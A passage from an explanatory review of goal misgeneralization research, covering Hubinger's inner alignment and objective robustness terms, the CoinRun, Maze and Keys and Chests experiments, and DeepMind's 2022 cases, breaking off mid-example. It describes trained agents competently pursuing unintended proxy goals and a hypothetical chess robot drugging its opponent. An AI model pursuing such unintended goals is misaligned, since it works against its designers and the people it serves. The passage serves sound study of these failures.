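A system's position on the axes is easier to determine when its designers wrote the objective by hand. In a later exchange under the same note, a reader asked for an example of a capability failure that wasn't also an objective failure. The reply gave the example of robots that plan by searching for actions that score well on a hand-written reward function. These robots often do poorly in unfamiliar surroundings because their search is too weak to find a good plan. An engineer can read the program, confirm that the reward function is still correct, and attribute the failure to the search. Engineers usually can't check a trained network this way because its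 objective isn't written in code.

On 30 September 2019, the Alignment Newsletter called the two axes *capability robustness* and *alignment robustness* in an issue's headline, and the first name remained in use.

### The green arrow

Mikulik's note was about mesa-optimizers. It was unclear whether the distinction between capability and objective robustness depended on them, and a maze that Hubinger described in September 2019 became the test case.

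He imagined training an agent on small mazes with a green arrow marking the exit. The agent then faces a larger maze in which the arrow has moved somewhere else. It may be unable to navigate the larger maze. It may find the exit, as its designers intended. Or it may navigate the larger maze skillfully and arrive at the arrow. (One reader looked at the second maze and was honestly unsure which of the two the agent was supposed to reach. The agent's training data leave the same doubt.)

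The larger maze changes two things at once. Enlarging the maze tests capability robustness, or whether the agent can still find its way, while moving the arrow tests objective robustness, or where the agent is trying to go. In the discussion, Rohin Shah predicted that if only the arrow moved, a network with some memory would more likely than not keep its navigating skill and go to one place or the other. If the maze also grew, he thought complete failure more likely than not, depending on how the designers presented the maze to the network. An experimenter who wants to see the objective fail while the capability holds therefore needs a change that leaves the agent able to navigate.

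Hubinger initially thought the experiment required a network that searches internally, since otherwise there would be no objective to generalize badly. Shah disagreed, arguing that a network can learn rules of thumb that look nothing like search and still work in new places, and that an observer can infer its behavioral objective by taking the intentional stance. For example, an agent that has learned to follow open passages, back out of dead ends and turn toward green whenever it sees it might get through many mazes, reaching the arrow without comparing plans or storing an objective.

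A lunar lander described in January 2020 follows three explicit rules. When red ground is to its left, it fires its left thruster at 45 percent and its right at 50. When red ground is to its right, it swaps the two settings, and when red ground is directly below, it fires both thrusters at 35 percent. The landing pad is always red during training. If somebody then paints a crater red and the pad blue, the same rules will guide the lander competently into the crater.

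By February 2020, Hubinger was citing his maze as a clear example of how an agent can have one kind of robustness without the other, even if it isn't obviously running a search. He still suspected, with considerable uncertainty, that a system would need some form of search before its capabilities became robust enough to pose a serious risk.

### Hubinger's definitions

The maze example also exposed confusion over terms. In the 2019 paper, *inner alignment* meant bringing a mesa-optimizer's mesa-objective into line with the base objective, and *outer alignment* meant bringing the base objective into line with what the programmers want. But people, including Hubinger, had begun to call it an inner alignment failure whenever capabilities generalized and the objective didn't, even when they had no reason to think the system was a mesa-optimizer.

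*Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 9 November 2020) gave the wider idea its own name, *objective robustness*, and kept *inner alignment* for mesa-optimizers. It defines the terms as follows.

| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| Impact alignment | The agent takes no actions that people would judge bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic |
| Intent alignment | The optimal policy for the agent's behavioral objective is impact aligned with humans |
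| Outer alignment | All models that perform optimally on the objective function, given perfect training and unlimited data, are intent aligned |
| Objective robustness | The optimal policy for the agent's behavioral objective is impact aligned with the base objective |
| Capability robustness | The agent performs well on its behavioral objective even off-distribution |
| Inner alignment | The optimal policy for a mesa-optimizer's mesa-objective is impact aligned with the base objective |

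The "optimal policy" in several of these definitions is what the agent would do if it never made a mistake. The wording comes from a discussion beneath the post. Hubinger at first required only that the behavioral objective be aligned with humans, and a commenter asked what that meant for a robot that aims to beat its opponent at chess. A weak robot just makes good moves, while a stronger one with the same aim might drug its opponent's tea. Because the final definition refers to the optimal policy, whether an aim counts as aligned depends on what an agent would do if it pursued that aim perfectly. The weak chess robot would probably fail this test, although it isn't dangerous yet.

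Hubinger connected the terms in a diagram whose arrows stand for three implications:

$$\text{inner alignment} \Rightarrow \text{objective robustness}$$

$$\text{outer alignment} \wedge \text{objective robustness} \Rightarrow \text{intent alignment}$$

$$\text{intent alignment} \wedge \text{capability robustness} \Rightarrow \text{impact alignment}$$

The first holds because a mesa-optimizer chooses actions to serve its mesa-objective, so its behavior should reveal that objective. If the mesa-objective agrees with the base objective, the behavioral objective should too.

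Outer alignment guarantees that the base objective captures what people want, and objective robustness guarantees that the agent's behavioral objective, the goal it appears to pursue, is in line with the base objective. If both hold, that apparent goal is acceptable to people.

An agent with an acceptable goal can still get bad results if it pursues that goal incompetently, so the third implication adds capability robustness. An agent that pursues an acceptable goal effectively, even in new conditions, will not do things that people would judge bad.

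The arrows show implications that hold in only one direction. A robot whose network consists of steering habits may head for parcels wherever they are, and so have objective robustness without being a mesa-optimizer. A robot that stalls harmlessly in the aisle takes no action that anyone would call bad, so it may count as impact aligned without being capable.

The scheme sorts the earlier examples more finely than DeepMind's three categories did. The boat that shuttles over one arrow tile is a failure of outer alignment, and the robot at dock 4 is a failure of objective robustness. The stalled robot lacks capability robustness, provided its behavioral objective is still to fetch parcels. But someone who infers the objective only from the robot's behavior after the move might conclude that it aims to stand in the aisle and does so perfectly. The 2019 paper had conceded that even a bottle cap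 has a trivial behavioral objective of this kind, which is to behave like a bottle cap. Critics later argued for this reason that the definitions of capability robustness and objective robustness are not distinct.

Hubinger also gave an equivalent diagram with robustness at the center instead of intent alignment. He defined robustness there as performing well on the base objective off-distribution, which is the usual, undivided sense of the term. An agent should be robust in this sense if it has both of the new properties, meaning that its behavioral objective agrees with the base objective and it performs well on its behavioral objective. An agent that performs poorly on the base objective off-distribution lacks at least one of these properties.

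### What counts as performing well

Shah welcomed the clarification but preferred not to divide the problem this sharply. He expected performance to rise smoothly with more computing power, more data and larger models, without a clear divide between capability robustness and objective robustness. The green arrow is some evidence against him, since it is easy to describe an agent that has all the skill it needs but goes to the wrong place. But his expectation was about the systems that engineers will actually train, and a thought experiment can't show how often those systems will fail this way.

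A reviewer of the post raised a more basic objection to capability robustness, which requires an agent to perform "well" off-distribution. The definition does not specify what counts as performing well, or in which situations the agent must do so. The reviewer pointed to the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method beats all others across every possible environment. Any habit that serves the warehouse robot in new buildings would fail in some conceivable building. Since no agent can perform well everywhere, the definition must implicitly cover only some new situations. The reviewer guessed that it might also assume an agent that keeps learning after deployment, or one that notices unfamiliar conditions and fails gracefully.

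The reviewer tested the third implication with the example of a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a system that causes a catastrophe. If the implication holds, the researcher must lack capability robustness. But the researcher may be excellent at the job, and the reviewer couldn't see in what sense this was a failure of capability. Treating foresight as part of competence would save the implication, but it would also make every honest mistake that turns out badly a failure of capability.

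A practical answer to the objection about range is to specify the shifts. For example, the misdirected robot can meet the standard "reaches dock 4 in at least 95 of 100 runs after the parcels have moved to another dock in the same building", but the stalled one can't. Capability robustness is then relative to a list of new situations that somebody has to draw up. The same robot might reach every dock in its own warehouse but fail in a building with ramps.

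## The first experiments in reinforcement learning (2021 to 2022)

By the end of 2020, researchers had definitions of capability robustness and objective robustness, but nobody had deliberately trained an agent to show one without the other. The red doors, the lamp and the green arrow were thought experiments. Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco, Lee Sharkey, Jacob Pfau and James Le met through the AI Safety Camp, a program for small research teams. They trained agents in simple video games and then tested the agents in altered versions of those games.

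In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) reported four experiments that were, to their knowledge, the first explicit demonstrations of objective robustness failures. Langosco and colleagues presented a revised version at ICML, a machine learning conference, in July 2022. They called the same failure goal misgeneralization and added several measurements.

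### Training on one version of a game, testing on another

All four experiments use games from Procgen. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, by Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, introduced this suite of 16 games to test how efficiently agents learn and how well they generalize. A program generates a new layout for each level, which provides the varied training that goal misgeneralization requires and means an agent can't succeed by memorizing a route.

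Koch and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, unless they stated otherwise. Each training run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with a network that has two outputs. The *actor* gives a probability for each possible action. The *critic* estimates the value of the current situation, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

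$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k} \,\middle|\, s_t = s\right], \qquad \gamma = 0.999$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps from now. With this $\gamma$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 90 percent of its full amount. When an action turns out better than the critic estimated, PPO makes that action more likely in similar situations, but limits how far each update can change the policy. After training, the actor chooses actions without the critic. These agents had no memory, so they chose each action from the current image alone.

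The agents never saw the test versions during training. The games and the changes were as follows.

| Experiment | What earns the reward | Training version | Test version | What the agent pursued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching the coin | Coin always at the far right | Coin in a random place | The far right |
| Maze, first variant | Reaching the cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | The top right corner |
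| Maze, second variant | Reaching the yellow gem | Yellow gem in a random place | A yellow star and a red gem, in random places | The yellow star |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Keys |

Koch and colleagues define the failure in terms of two reward functions. Training uses a reward $R$, which depends on the situation, the action and the situation that results. After a distribution shift, an agent suffers an objective robustness failure if it gets little of $R$ because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different function $R' \neq R$. This $R'$ is its behavioral objective. To avoid crediting a randomly moving agent with an objective, they require that describing the agent as pursuing $R'$ help to predict what it does. (The 2022 version adds a statistical definition.)

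### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. The team trained the agent on the ordinary game, then tested it on newly generated levels with the coin moved to a random but accessible spot.

The agent generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and continued to the end of the level, where, according to Rohin Shah's summary of the work, it jumped. It still avoided obstacles and enemies even though the levels were new to it, so a loss of skill is a poor explanation for the low reward.

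A different change to the same game can cause a capability failure. In slides for the conference talk, Langosco and colleagues showed CoinRun with altered image contrast, which corrupted the agent's observations.

#### Displacing the coin during training

Koch and colleagues tested how much the coin's position had to vary during training for agents to learn the intended goal. They trained separate agents with the coin in a random place 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent of the time, then tested them all with the coin always in a random place. They counted a failure of objective when the agent missed the coin but reached the end of the level, and a failure of capability when it died or got stuck before reaching either.

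The failures of objective became less common as the share of displaced coins grew. At 2 percent they were already only about a third as frequent as at 0 percent, as the commenter adamShimi pointed out beneath *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a companion post to the preprint. (The username jbkjr is Koch's.)

A small difference in reward was enough to change what most of the agents pursued. When the coin is at the end of the level, as it is in 98 percent of levels, an agent that runs for the end earns as much as an equally skilled agent that runs for the coin. In the other levels it may miss the coin, though it will sometimes pick it up by accident. Ignoring the discount for delay, it therefore loses at most 2 percent of the reward.

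The result also rules out the possibility that the original agent ignored the coin because it lacked the skill to recognize it. Networks of this kind learned to go after coins when training favored doing so.

The remedy takes a designer little effort but requires a good guess about what the robot might be learning. The warehouse engineers could have moved the parcels on one day in fifty, but only if they had suspected that the robot might be learning to go to the dock. Moving the parcels would not separate them from the yellow lamp if someone moved the lamp too.

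#### Two ways of counting lost capability

The agents trained with displaced coins had fewer objective failures but more capability failures. adamShimi suggested that a few displaced coins might teach an agent that it has to do something more complicated than go right, without making it competent enough to do it. He wondered how to test this by experiment.

The 2021 preprint's method of counting also leaves open the more mundane possibility that a rise in deaths results from pursuing the right goal. An agent that runs for the end of the level takes the kind of route it practiced throughout training. An agent that goes after the coin may have to make detours, and may die more often on the way even if it is just as skilled.

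In the 2022 version, Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures on training levels. The coin is nearly always at the end of these levels, so the agents make nearly the same trip and can be compared more fairly. However, the count now measures how well an agent learned the game in the first place, not whether its skill survives a shift. The 2021 count included the shift but did not separate the agent's skill from the difficulty of the trip.

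The 2022 version also accounts for coins that agents collect by accident. An agent running for the end of the level will hit some coins along the way, so its coin count overstates how much it pursues them. Langosco and colleagues therefore included a baseline with an invisible coin, which agents could collect only by accident because they couldn't see it.

As an invented example, suppose an agent collects 40 percent of the coins when they are invisible. If it also collects 40 percent when they are visible, seeing the coins makes no difference to where it goes. If it collects 70 percent, seeing them does affect where it goes, even though it still misses 30 percent. Without the invisible-coin baseline, someone might take the 40 percent in the first case as a sign that the agent was trying to collect coins and often failing.

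### Cheese in the corner

The first Maze experiment is a version of the green-arrow maze that Hubinger had proposed in 2019, with cheese in place of the arrow. In the standard Procgen game, the cheese can be anywhere in the maze. The team altered the training version so that it was always in the top right corner, then tested the agent in the standard game. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. (The preprint's text says "lower right" in two places, evidently by mistake, since its own caption and the companion post both give the top right.)

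The result fits Shah's prediction that an agent would probably still be able to navigate if only the arrow moved, although he had in mind a network with some memory and the one tested had none.

The team suspected that the networks preferred a position to an object because "move as far right as possible" is a simple rule for choosing actions. adamShimi objected that this explanation fits CoinRun better than the maze. Reaching the top right corner of a maze means finding a path, sometimes by going left or down, so aiming for the corner instead of the cheese saves much less effort than running right instead of aiming for the coin. He thought the size of this saving might determine how many examples it takes to correct a goal. If so, it was surprising that CoinRun had needed so few, since the saving there could be large.

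In other training runs, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the corner instead of at a fixed spot, and they varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions ignored the cheese less often in the test.

Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner weakens the link between the two less than displacing the coins did in CoinRun. When the region is small, an agent can do well in training by going toward the corner and looking for cheese once it is close. Because the agent responds to the cheese in every training maze, an observer could easily conclude that it had learned the intended goal. In a test maze with the cheese on the opposite side, it might never get close enough to respond. In CoinRun, a few coins placed anywhere in the level penalize every policy that starts by running to the end.

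### Color or shape

In the second Maze experiment, the agent trained to reach a yellow gem that could be anywhere in the maze, so it could not rely on position. The test maze contained a yellow star and a red gem, which forced the agent to choose between the color and the shape of its original target.

The 2021 preprint reports that the agent always went to the yellow star, except when it occasionally got stuck in a corner. In the 2022 version, the agent chose color in 89 percent of 102 mazes. Treating the mazes as independent draws gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 82 to 94 percent, so this agent clearly preferred color. The interval doesn't account for how the preference might vary if the agent were retrained from different random weights. Brown and Young's later maze agents tended to follow shape, so color isn't always the stronger cue.

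It is less clear that this agent failed. In the other games, the coin, the cheese and the chests are still there after the shift, so the original reward still determines what the agent should do. Here, two new objects have replaced the yellow gem that earned the reward. Koch and colleagues say that the star would be the wrong choice for an agent meant to collect gems but the right one for an agent meant to collect yellow things.

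The experiment is therefore better evidence about inductive bias than about failure, because the agent strongly preferred one cue even though the training data favored neither. adamShimi asked whether one could reverse the preference, perhaps by adding objects with the gem's color but a different shape to the training mazes. If those objects earned nothing, an agent that followed color would waste time on them, so training would tend to favor shape.

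### Too many keys

Keys and Chests is the only experiment in which the proxy, collecting keys, is a step toward the reward. Matthew Barnett had suggested the game in 2019, and the team built it from Heist, another Procgen game. The agent moves through a maze and picks up keys, which earn no reward by themselves. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens, the key is used up, and the agent gets a reward.

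Suppose, for illustration, that a training level has three keys and six chests. Each key opens one chest, and there is nearly always a chest nearby, so an agent does well by concentrating on the keys. If a test level has six keys and three chests, three keys are enough to open every chest, and the agent should stop looking for keys once it has three.

The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Koch and colleagues describe its behavioral objective as collecting as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests. They point out that collecting the surplus keys reduces the discounted reward because it delays the chests, though the reduction can be small. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a 100-step detour reduces the discounted reward from each delayed chest by about a tenth.

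adamShimi proposed a slightly different description, "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". An agent with that objective would eventually get every reward, only later than necessary, and would be a much milder case than the CoinRun agent. The 2022 version shows that the reward was much lower in the test game than in training, but this doesn't decide between the two descriptions. The number of chests an agent can open depends on whichever object is scarcer, so the most it could earn may itself have differed between the two versions.

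The game displays the agent's keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them. This is good evidence that keys attracted the agent, but also evidence against its competence, because it already had those keys. In training, where chests were plentiful, it probably seldom had spare keys for long, so a row of them on the screen would have been unfamiliar. These episodes seem to belong in the corner of Mikulik's two-axis picture where neither the goal nor the competence carries over from training. They also show that one trained agent can fail in different ways in the same test.

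### What the critic valued

"Reach the end of the level" describes the CoinRun agent's behavior well, but the end of a level has several features, including a wall and being as far right as the agent can go. The team tried to find out which features mattered, partly by examining the network, and could compare their findings with an earlier analysis.

#### An agent that seemed to value coins

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained a CoinRun agent for about 2 billion time steps, until it failed only around 1 level in 200. They examined its critic with *attribution*, a method that divides the critic's estimate of future reward among the things in the image that raised or lowered it. The coin is the only source of reward in CoinRun, so the estimate amounts to the probability of finishing the level, discounted for delay.

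They found features inside the network that responded to particular objects, including buzzsaws, enemies and coins. Coins generally raised the estimate. It once jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single time step because a curved yellow-brown background shape happened to be next to a wall and the network misidentified it as a coin.

The model was public, and when the team ran it in the game with displaced coins, it behaved like their own agent. It went to the end of the level and ignored the coin unless it ran into it by accident. This was evidence against the natural conclusion from the earlier findings, that the agent was pursuing coins.

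Hilton and colleagues had noted a reason for caution in another context, while explaining why attribution sometimes has an unexpected sign. Coins and long walls appear together at the end of every level. If the estimate ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network can add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The totals are equal:

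$$1 + 1 = 3 - 1 = 2$$

Nothing in the training levels makes one division better than the other, so looking inside the network can leave the same kind of ambiguity as counting deliveries from dock 4.

Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. The share of levels it failed because of a buzzsaw rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while its other abilities hardly changed, which showed that the buzzsaw feature affected the agent's behavior. They made a similar edit for enemies moving left but reported none for coins. If they had removed the coin feature and the agent had still finished levels, they might have discovered its indifference to coins before anyone tested it with the coin moved.

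#### The same tools on displaced coins

jbkjr and Langosco used the attribution tools on levels with displaced coins, and the coin generally no longer raised the estimate. In the original analysis, one feature had clearly detected coins. On the altered levels, several features responded to coins together with buzzsaws or colored ground, and none seemed to detect a coin regardless of its surroundings. The two called these results somewhat inconclusive. They got a clearer one by following the critic's estimate through a single run. It may have reacted a little to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall at the far right.

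Jacob Hilton commented that there was "no doubt" the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he had several reservations about the analysis of the network. His model was trained on the original CoinRun, while the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the gray squares that show the agent's speed. The model therefore faced a larger shift than the team may have realized. The team had also used the altered levels to select which features to examine, so a coin feature might still have had some influence, but too little to be selected. If the coin did matter less, the early layers might respond to it less in an unusual place, or the later layers might give that response less weight. Hilton thought it was probably a mixture of both.

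#### Through the wall

The 2022 version tested the critic more directly. In a sample of 950, the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate, while the end wall had the highest value.

Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the actor was aiming for what the critic valued most, it should have stopped at the wall. In all 114 cases, the agent went through the wall and kept going.

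The actor and the critic had apparently learned different proxies, the wall for the critic and moving right for the actor. This is possible because PPO uses the critic only to evaluate how well an action turned out. In training, moving right always led to the wall and the coin, so the critic's estimates never conflicted with the actor's behavior.

The wall experiment also makes the behavioral objective more precise. "Reach the end of the level" and "keep going right" predict the same behavior unless the agent can go past the end, in which case only the second prediction is correct. The 114 cases are still weak evidence that the agent wanted anything on the far side, because training levels ended when it got the coin, so it never had occasion to learn to stop. A habit of pressing right would produce the same result as an aim of getting as far right as possible, and the definition Koch and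 colleagues use deliberately doesn't distinguish the two.

The disagreement complicates attempts to read a system's goal from its network. The critic is the obvious part to examine because it estimates how good a situation is, but here its estimates would have led to a wrong prediction of what the agent would do next. They might have led to a correct prediction for an agent that planned its moves by looking for situations with high estimates, since that agent would presumably have stayed near the wall.

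The appendix to the 2022 version includes maps of which pixels most affected the critic's estimate. The end wall has a large influence in both the training and the test game, while the coin, enemies and buzzsaws occasionally have some influence. It was hard to interpret whether an influence was positive or negative (buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate), so the appendix relies only on the size of the influence. It concludes that the wall seems more important to the critic than the coin, but that the coin may matter somewhat. The maps therefore support a weaker conclusion than the sample of 950 does.

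### From existence to frequency

Koch and colleagues write that their experiments show that objective robustness failures exist but don't prove that they will occur in problems of interest. They designed the experiments to show the failure as clearly as possible, and chose test versions in which the proxy and the reward led to different places. The percentages describe how particular agents behaved in those tests. The 89 percent for color, for example, is not an estimate of what share of trained systems would pursue a wrong goal after an ordinary change in their surroundings. Such an estimate would require a sample of realistic tasks and of the changes that happen to them, whereas these four games were selected for clarity.

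CoinRun provides a little more than an existence proof. In the first Maze experiment, the team created the coincidence between the cheese and the corner. In CoinRun, the coincidence was already part of the game, which other people had built to test whether agents generalize. Hilton and colleagues had trained their agent for a different purpose, with a different network and for ten times as many steps, and it had the same fault. So a training environment can contain a proxy that nobody intended, and an agent can finish 99.5 percent of its levels without anyone noticing the fault. The fault had no consequences until someone moved the coin, and the experiments don't show how often similar changes will occur in the world.

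In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent could not tell which of the two the designers cared about. One might object that this made the test unfair. Koch and colleagues agree that the agent could not tell, but argue that this is what makes the problem difficult. They compare it with inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer who sees an agent's behavior in one environment usually can't tell which of many rewards it is maximizing. The agent in their experiments is in the observer's position, because many reward functions fit everything it has experienced. Earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning had shown that watching the agent in other environments can narrow the possibilities, and the displaced coins did much the same for the CoinRun agents.

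The objection doesn't weaken the demonstration, because a system that goes to the wrong place is a problem for its designer whether or not the agent is to blame. It is a better reason to doubt that such failures are common, since perfect proxies may be rare outside games. Misplacing the coin 2 percent of the time during training was enough to remove most of the failures, and real training data are usually messier than that. But Koch and colleagues argue that almost every real problem needs varied training and that complex environments are full of proxies. An example that separates one proxy from the goal may not separate the others. The four games can't show which consideration matters more, because each was built around a single ambiguity that the experimenters already knew about.

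## Goal misgeneralization gets its name and a wider range of cases (2022)

One small team ran all four game experiments with one learning algorithm and called the problem "objective robustness failure". The name changed to "goal misgeneralization" during 2022, and in October a group at DeepMind published five more cases, two of them in language models.

### Why the name changed

Rohin Shah proposed the term "goal misgeneralization". Langosco and colleagues adopted it in the 2022 version of their paper because the old name was easy to confuse with reward misspecification and because they wanted to avoid using two names for the same kind of failure.

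The term "objective robustness failure" was easy to misread as a fault in the reward function, because researchers often call the reward function "the objective". In CoinRun, the agent was rewarded for reaching the coin both during training and afterwards, but it ran past the coin anyway. Readers are at least more likely to take "goal" to mean the agent's goal.

The failure also had too many names. Christiano's "malign failures" and the "reward-result gap" both covered it but were broader, and some people called it an "inner alignment failure". Langosco and colleagues deliberately avoided the vocabulary of mesa-optimization because they wanted a term that stressed the connection to out-of-distribution generalization and did not depend on a notion of optimization.

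The new name has its own weakness, because "misgeneralization" implies that there is a right way to generalize, and sometimes there isn't. When the Maze agent had to choose between the color and the shape of its old target, either choice would have been wrong only if the designers had wanted the other.

### Wrong feedback and incomplete feedback

Shah and colleagues published *Goal Misgeneralization* on 4 October 2022. Their definition covers learning algorithms in general, not just reinforcement learning. They distinguish goal misgeneralization from specification gaming using the ideal, design and revealed specifications from DeepMind's 2018 scheme, which they rename objectives. In specification gaming, the design objective differs from the ideal one, so the feedback is wrong. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is correct but consistent with several goals, and the revealed objective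 is one that nobody wanted.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking the block up and placing it is fairly difficult, so the arm flipped the red block over instead, which put the bottom face on top and earned the reward without any stacking.

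In an invented variant of this example, the designers correct the reward so that the arm receives it only when the red block rests on the blue one. In every training episode, the blue block stands in the middle of the table. After training, somebody moves it to the edge. The arm picks up the red block, carries it smoothly to the middle of the table and sets it down on the bare surface, so it receives no reward. This is goal misgeneralization. If the blue block had moved during training, the correct reward would have favored proper stacking. Under the first reward, the arm could still have learned to flip the red block, even if it had trained with the blue block in many positions.

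The 2022 contrast works only if "specification" means the feedback alone. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues used "task specification" more broadly, to include the choice of training environment. By that usage, a blue block that never moves is a flaw in the specification, and both arms have the same kind of fault. Krakovna worked on both papers, so this is probably a change of usage rather than a disagreement.

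The narrower reading has the practical advantage that an engineer can check it by going through the rewards the arm received and judging whether each one was right. This is easy when a program computes the reward, but much harder when the feedback comes from people, as in the InstructGPT case.

### What counts as a case

Shah and colleagues set three requirements for goal misgeneralization. The system must *misgeneralize*, which means that it does well in training but badly in some new situation. It must *retain capabilities* in the new situation, and they count as capabilities the things a system could quickly learn to do. Finally, there must be an *attributable goal*, which is a goal that fits the system's behavior in the new situation.

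The last requirement rules out many candidate examples. The team had guessed that a language model used to summarize news articles might learn that stating facts about the world is important, and so might make up facts when summarizing essays that contained none. In a reply quoted in *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a companion post to the paper, Shah recalled that the model did sometimes make up facts. But it generally seemed to be doing weird things rather than competently pursuing a goal, so the team left the example out. He said they had tried lots of other ideas that never became good enough to publish. Because the published cases were selected this way, they can't show how often a language model given unfamiliar material would competently pursue the wrong goal rather than just behave oddly.

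The table lists the five cases the paper reports. All the systems date from 2022 or earlier, and much more capable language models have since replaced the two in the table.

| Case | What the designers wanted | Goal the system appeared to pursue | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monster Gridworld | Collect apples and avoid monsters | Collect apples and shields | No monsters were left |
| Tree Gridworld | Chop trees at a rate that can last | Chop trees as fast as possible | Trees became scarce |
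| Linear expressions | Evaluate an expression, asking only what is necessary | Ask a question, then evaluate | Nothing was unknown |
| Cultural transmission | Visit spheres in the right order | Copy the guide | The guide was wrong |
| InstructGPT | Be helpful, truthful and harmless | Be informative, even when that is harmful | Disputed |

### Shields after the monsters are gone

In Monster Gridworld, an agent moves around a small board, earning 1 point for each apple it collects and losing 1 point whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing. When a monster attacks an agent that has a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. A good player therefore collects shields while monsters remain and concentrates on apples once the monsters are gone.

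Shah and colleagues trained separate agents on episodes of 25, 100 and 200 steps, then compared them over 200 steps. Monsters are nearly always present in the first 25 steps, so the agent trained on the shortest episodes had rarely encountered a board without them. When no monsters remained, it still made detours to collect shields. The agents trained on 100 and 200 steps switched to collecting apples, and their results were almost identical.

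The comparison is well controlled because the agents differed only in the length of their training episodes. Like the keys in Keys and Chests, the shields help an agent earn reward but give no reward themselves. The extra 75 steps per episode exposed the agent to situations in which shields were useless, a role similar to that of the displaced coins in CoinRun.

The case easily meets the first two requirements, because the agent earned less than it could have but still moved efficiently toward the things it collected. It is less certain that the agent had a wrong goal. It may have kept collecting shields on the empty board because it mistakenly expected more monsters to appear.

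The team knew from the beginning which failure they wanted to show, but producing it took some work. At first, Shah recalled, the agent learned to run away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the team made the monsters faster than the agent. At another stage the agent seemed to wander roughly at random. Shah thought the apples and shields had probably been packed so densely that planning a path helped little, in which case the team would have spread them out. He was writing from memory and warned that some of the details were probably wrong. The wandering was a capability failure, which the team had to fix before they could show goal misgeneralization.

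### A shortage that the agent causes

In the earlier experiments, somebody else changed the agent's surroundings. In Tree Gridworld, the agent changes them itself.

The agent earns reward by chopping down trees. New trees grow faster when more trees are standing, and extremely slowly when none are. The agent never stops learning, so there is no separate test phase. The best policy is to chop sustainably and chop less when trees are scarce.

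At first the agent was bad at chopping. If, to use invented numbers, a full board grows two new trees per step and the agent can fell only one, chopping at full speed never thins the trees. The agent's experience is then the same whether its goal is to chop sustainably or to chop as fast as possible. Once it can fell five trees per step, the two goals lead to different behavior. The agent in the experiment became good at chopping, cut down every tree and then got almost no reward for a long time. It eventually learned to chop sustainably, but only because the trees grew back.

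The distribution shift here came from the agent's own improvement. Continual learning does not necessarily prevent goal misgeneralization, because it corrects a wrong goal only after the system has acted on it, and only if the system can still do better. According to the companion post, any moment when a system acts can be treated as the test, and everything before it as the training. The post adds that if the rules had been slightly different, so that extinct trees never returned, the agent could never have recovered.

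One could fairly object that this agent failed because it was ignorant, not because it had the wrong goal. It had never seen a shortage, so it could not have learned that trees grow back slowly when few are left, and a more farsighted agent with the same goal might have stopped in time. The agent clearly retained its skill at chopping, but it is doubtful that it could also look ahead, and the intended goal requires both.

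Tree Gridworld also came about partly by accident. The team had planned a version of Monster Gridworld for an agent that never stops learning, but they couldn't find an algorithm that worked, and the agent usually failed even to pick up shields. After quite a while, they realized they could remove the shields and still show a similar problem.

### "What's 6?"

The third case involves no reward. DeepMind's announcement of the paper, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), describes how the team asked Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to evaluate expressions such as $x + y - 3$. To do so, Gopher had to ask the user for the values of $x$ and $y$.

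In place of training, the team put ten worked examples in the prompt, each with two unknown variables, and left the model's weights unchanged. This is called *few-shot learning*. Anyone can read all ten examples and confirm that they are right, but none of them shows what to do when there are no unknown variables.

Gopher then received expressions with zero, one or three unknowns. With one or three, it generalized correctly, so it hadn't simply learned to output two questions. With none, it always output at least one question, such as "What's 6?", before it answered.

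It is odd to call this a goal, because a question followed the expression in all ten examples, and a model that continues text in the pattern of its examples would also ask one. Still, attributing to Gopher the goal "ask at least one question and then answer" gives a testable prediction, which Gopher's behavior confirmed.

The harm was also small, since the user just had to answer a silly question. The case is interesting because it extends the failure to a system that learned the task from ten lines of text, without reinforcement learning or any change to its weights. The team guessed at the outset that a system that must gather information to do a task might come to gather it for its own sake. According to Shah, the experiment based on this guess worked immediately.

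### A guide who goes wrong

The team designed those three cases to show the failure, but the fourth came out of a DeepMind project on how an agent can learn from others.

In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an agent explores a simulated landscape with hills, obstacles and colored spheres. It should visit the spheres in a cyclic order that it does not know. The first sphere it visits always earns 1 point. After that, the right sphere earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and going straight back to the sphere it just visited earns nothing. During training, a scripted guide that knows the order visits the spheres correctly. The guide disappears part of the time, so the agent has to remember the route.

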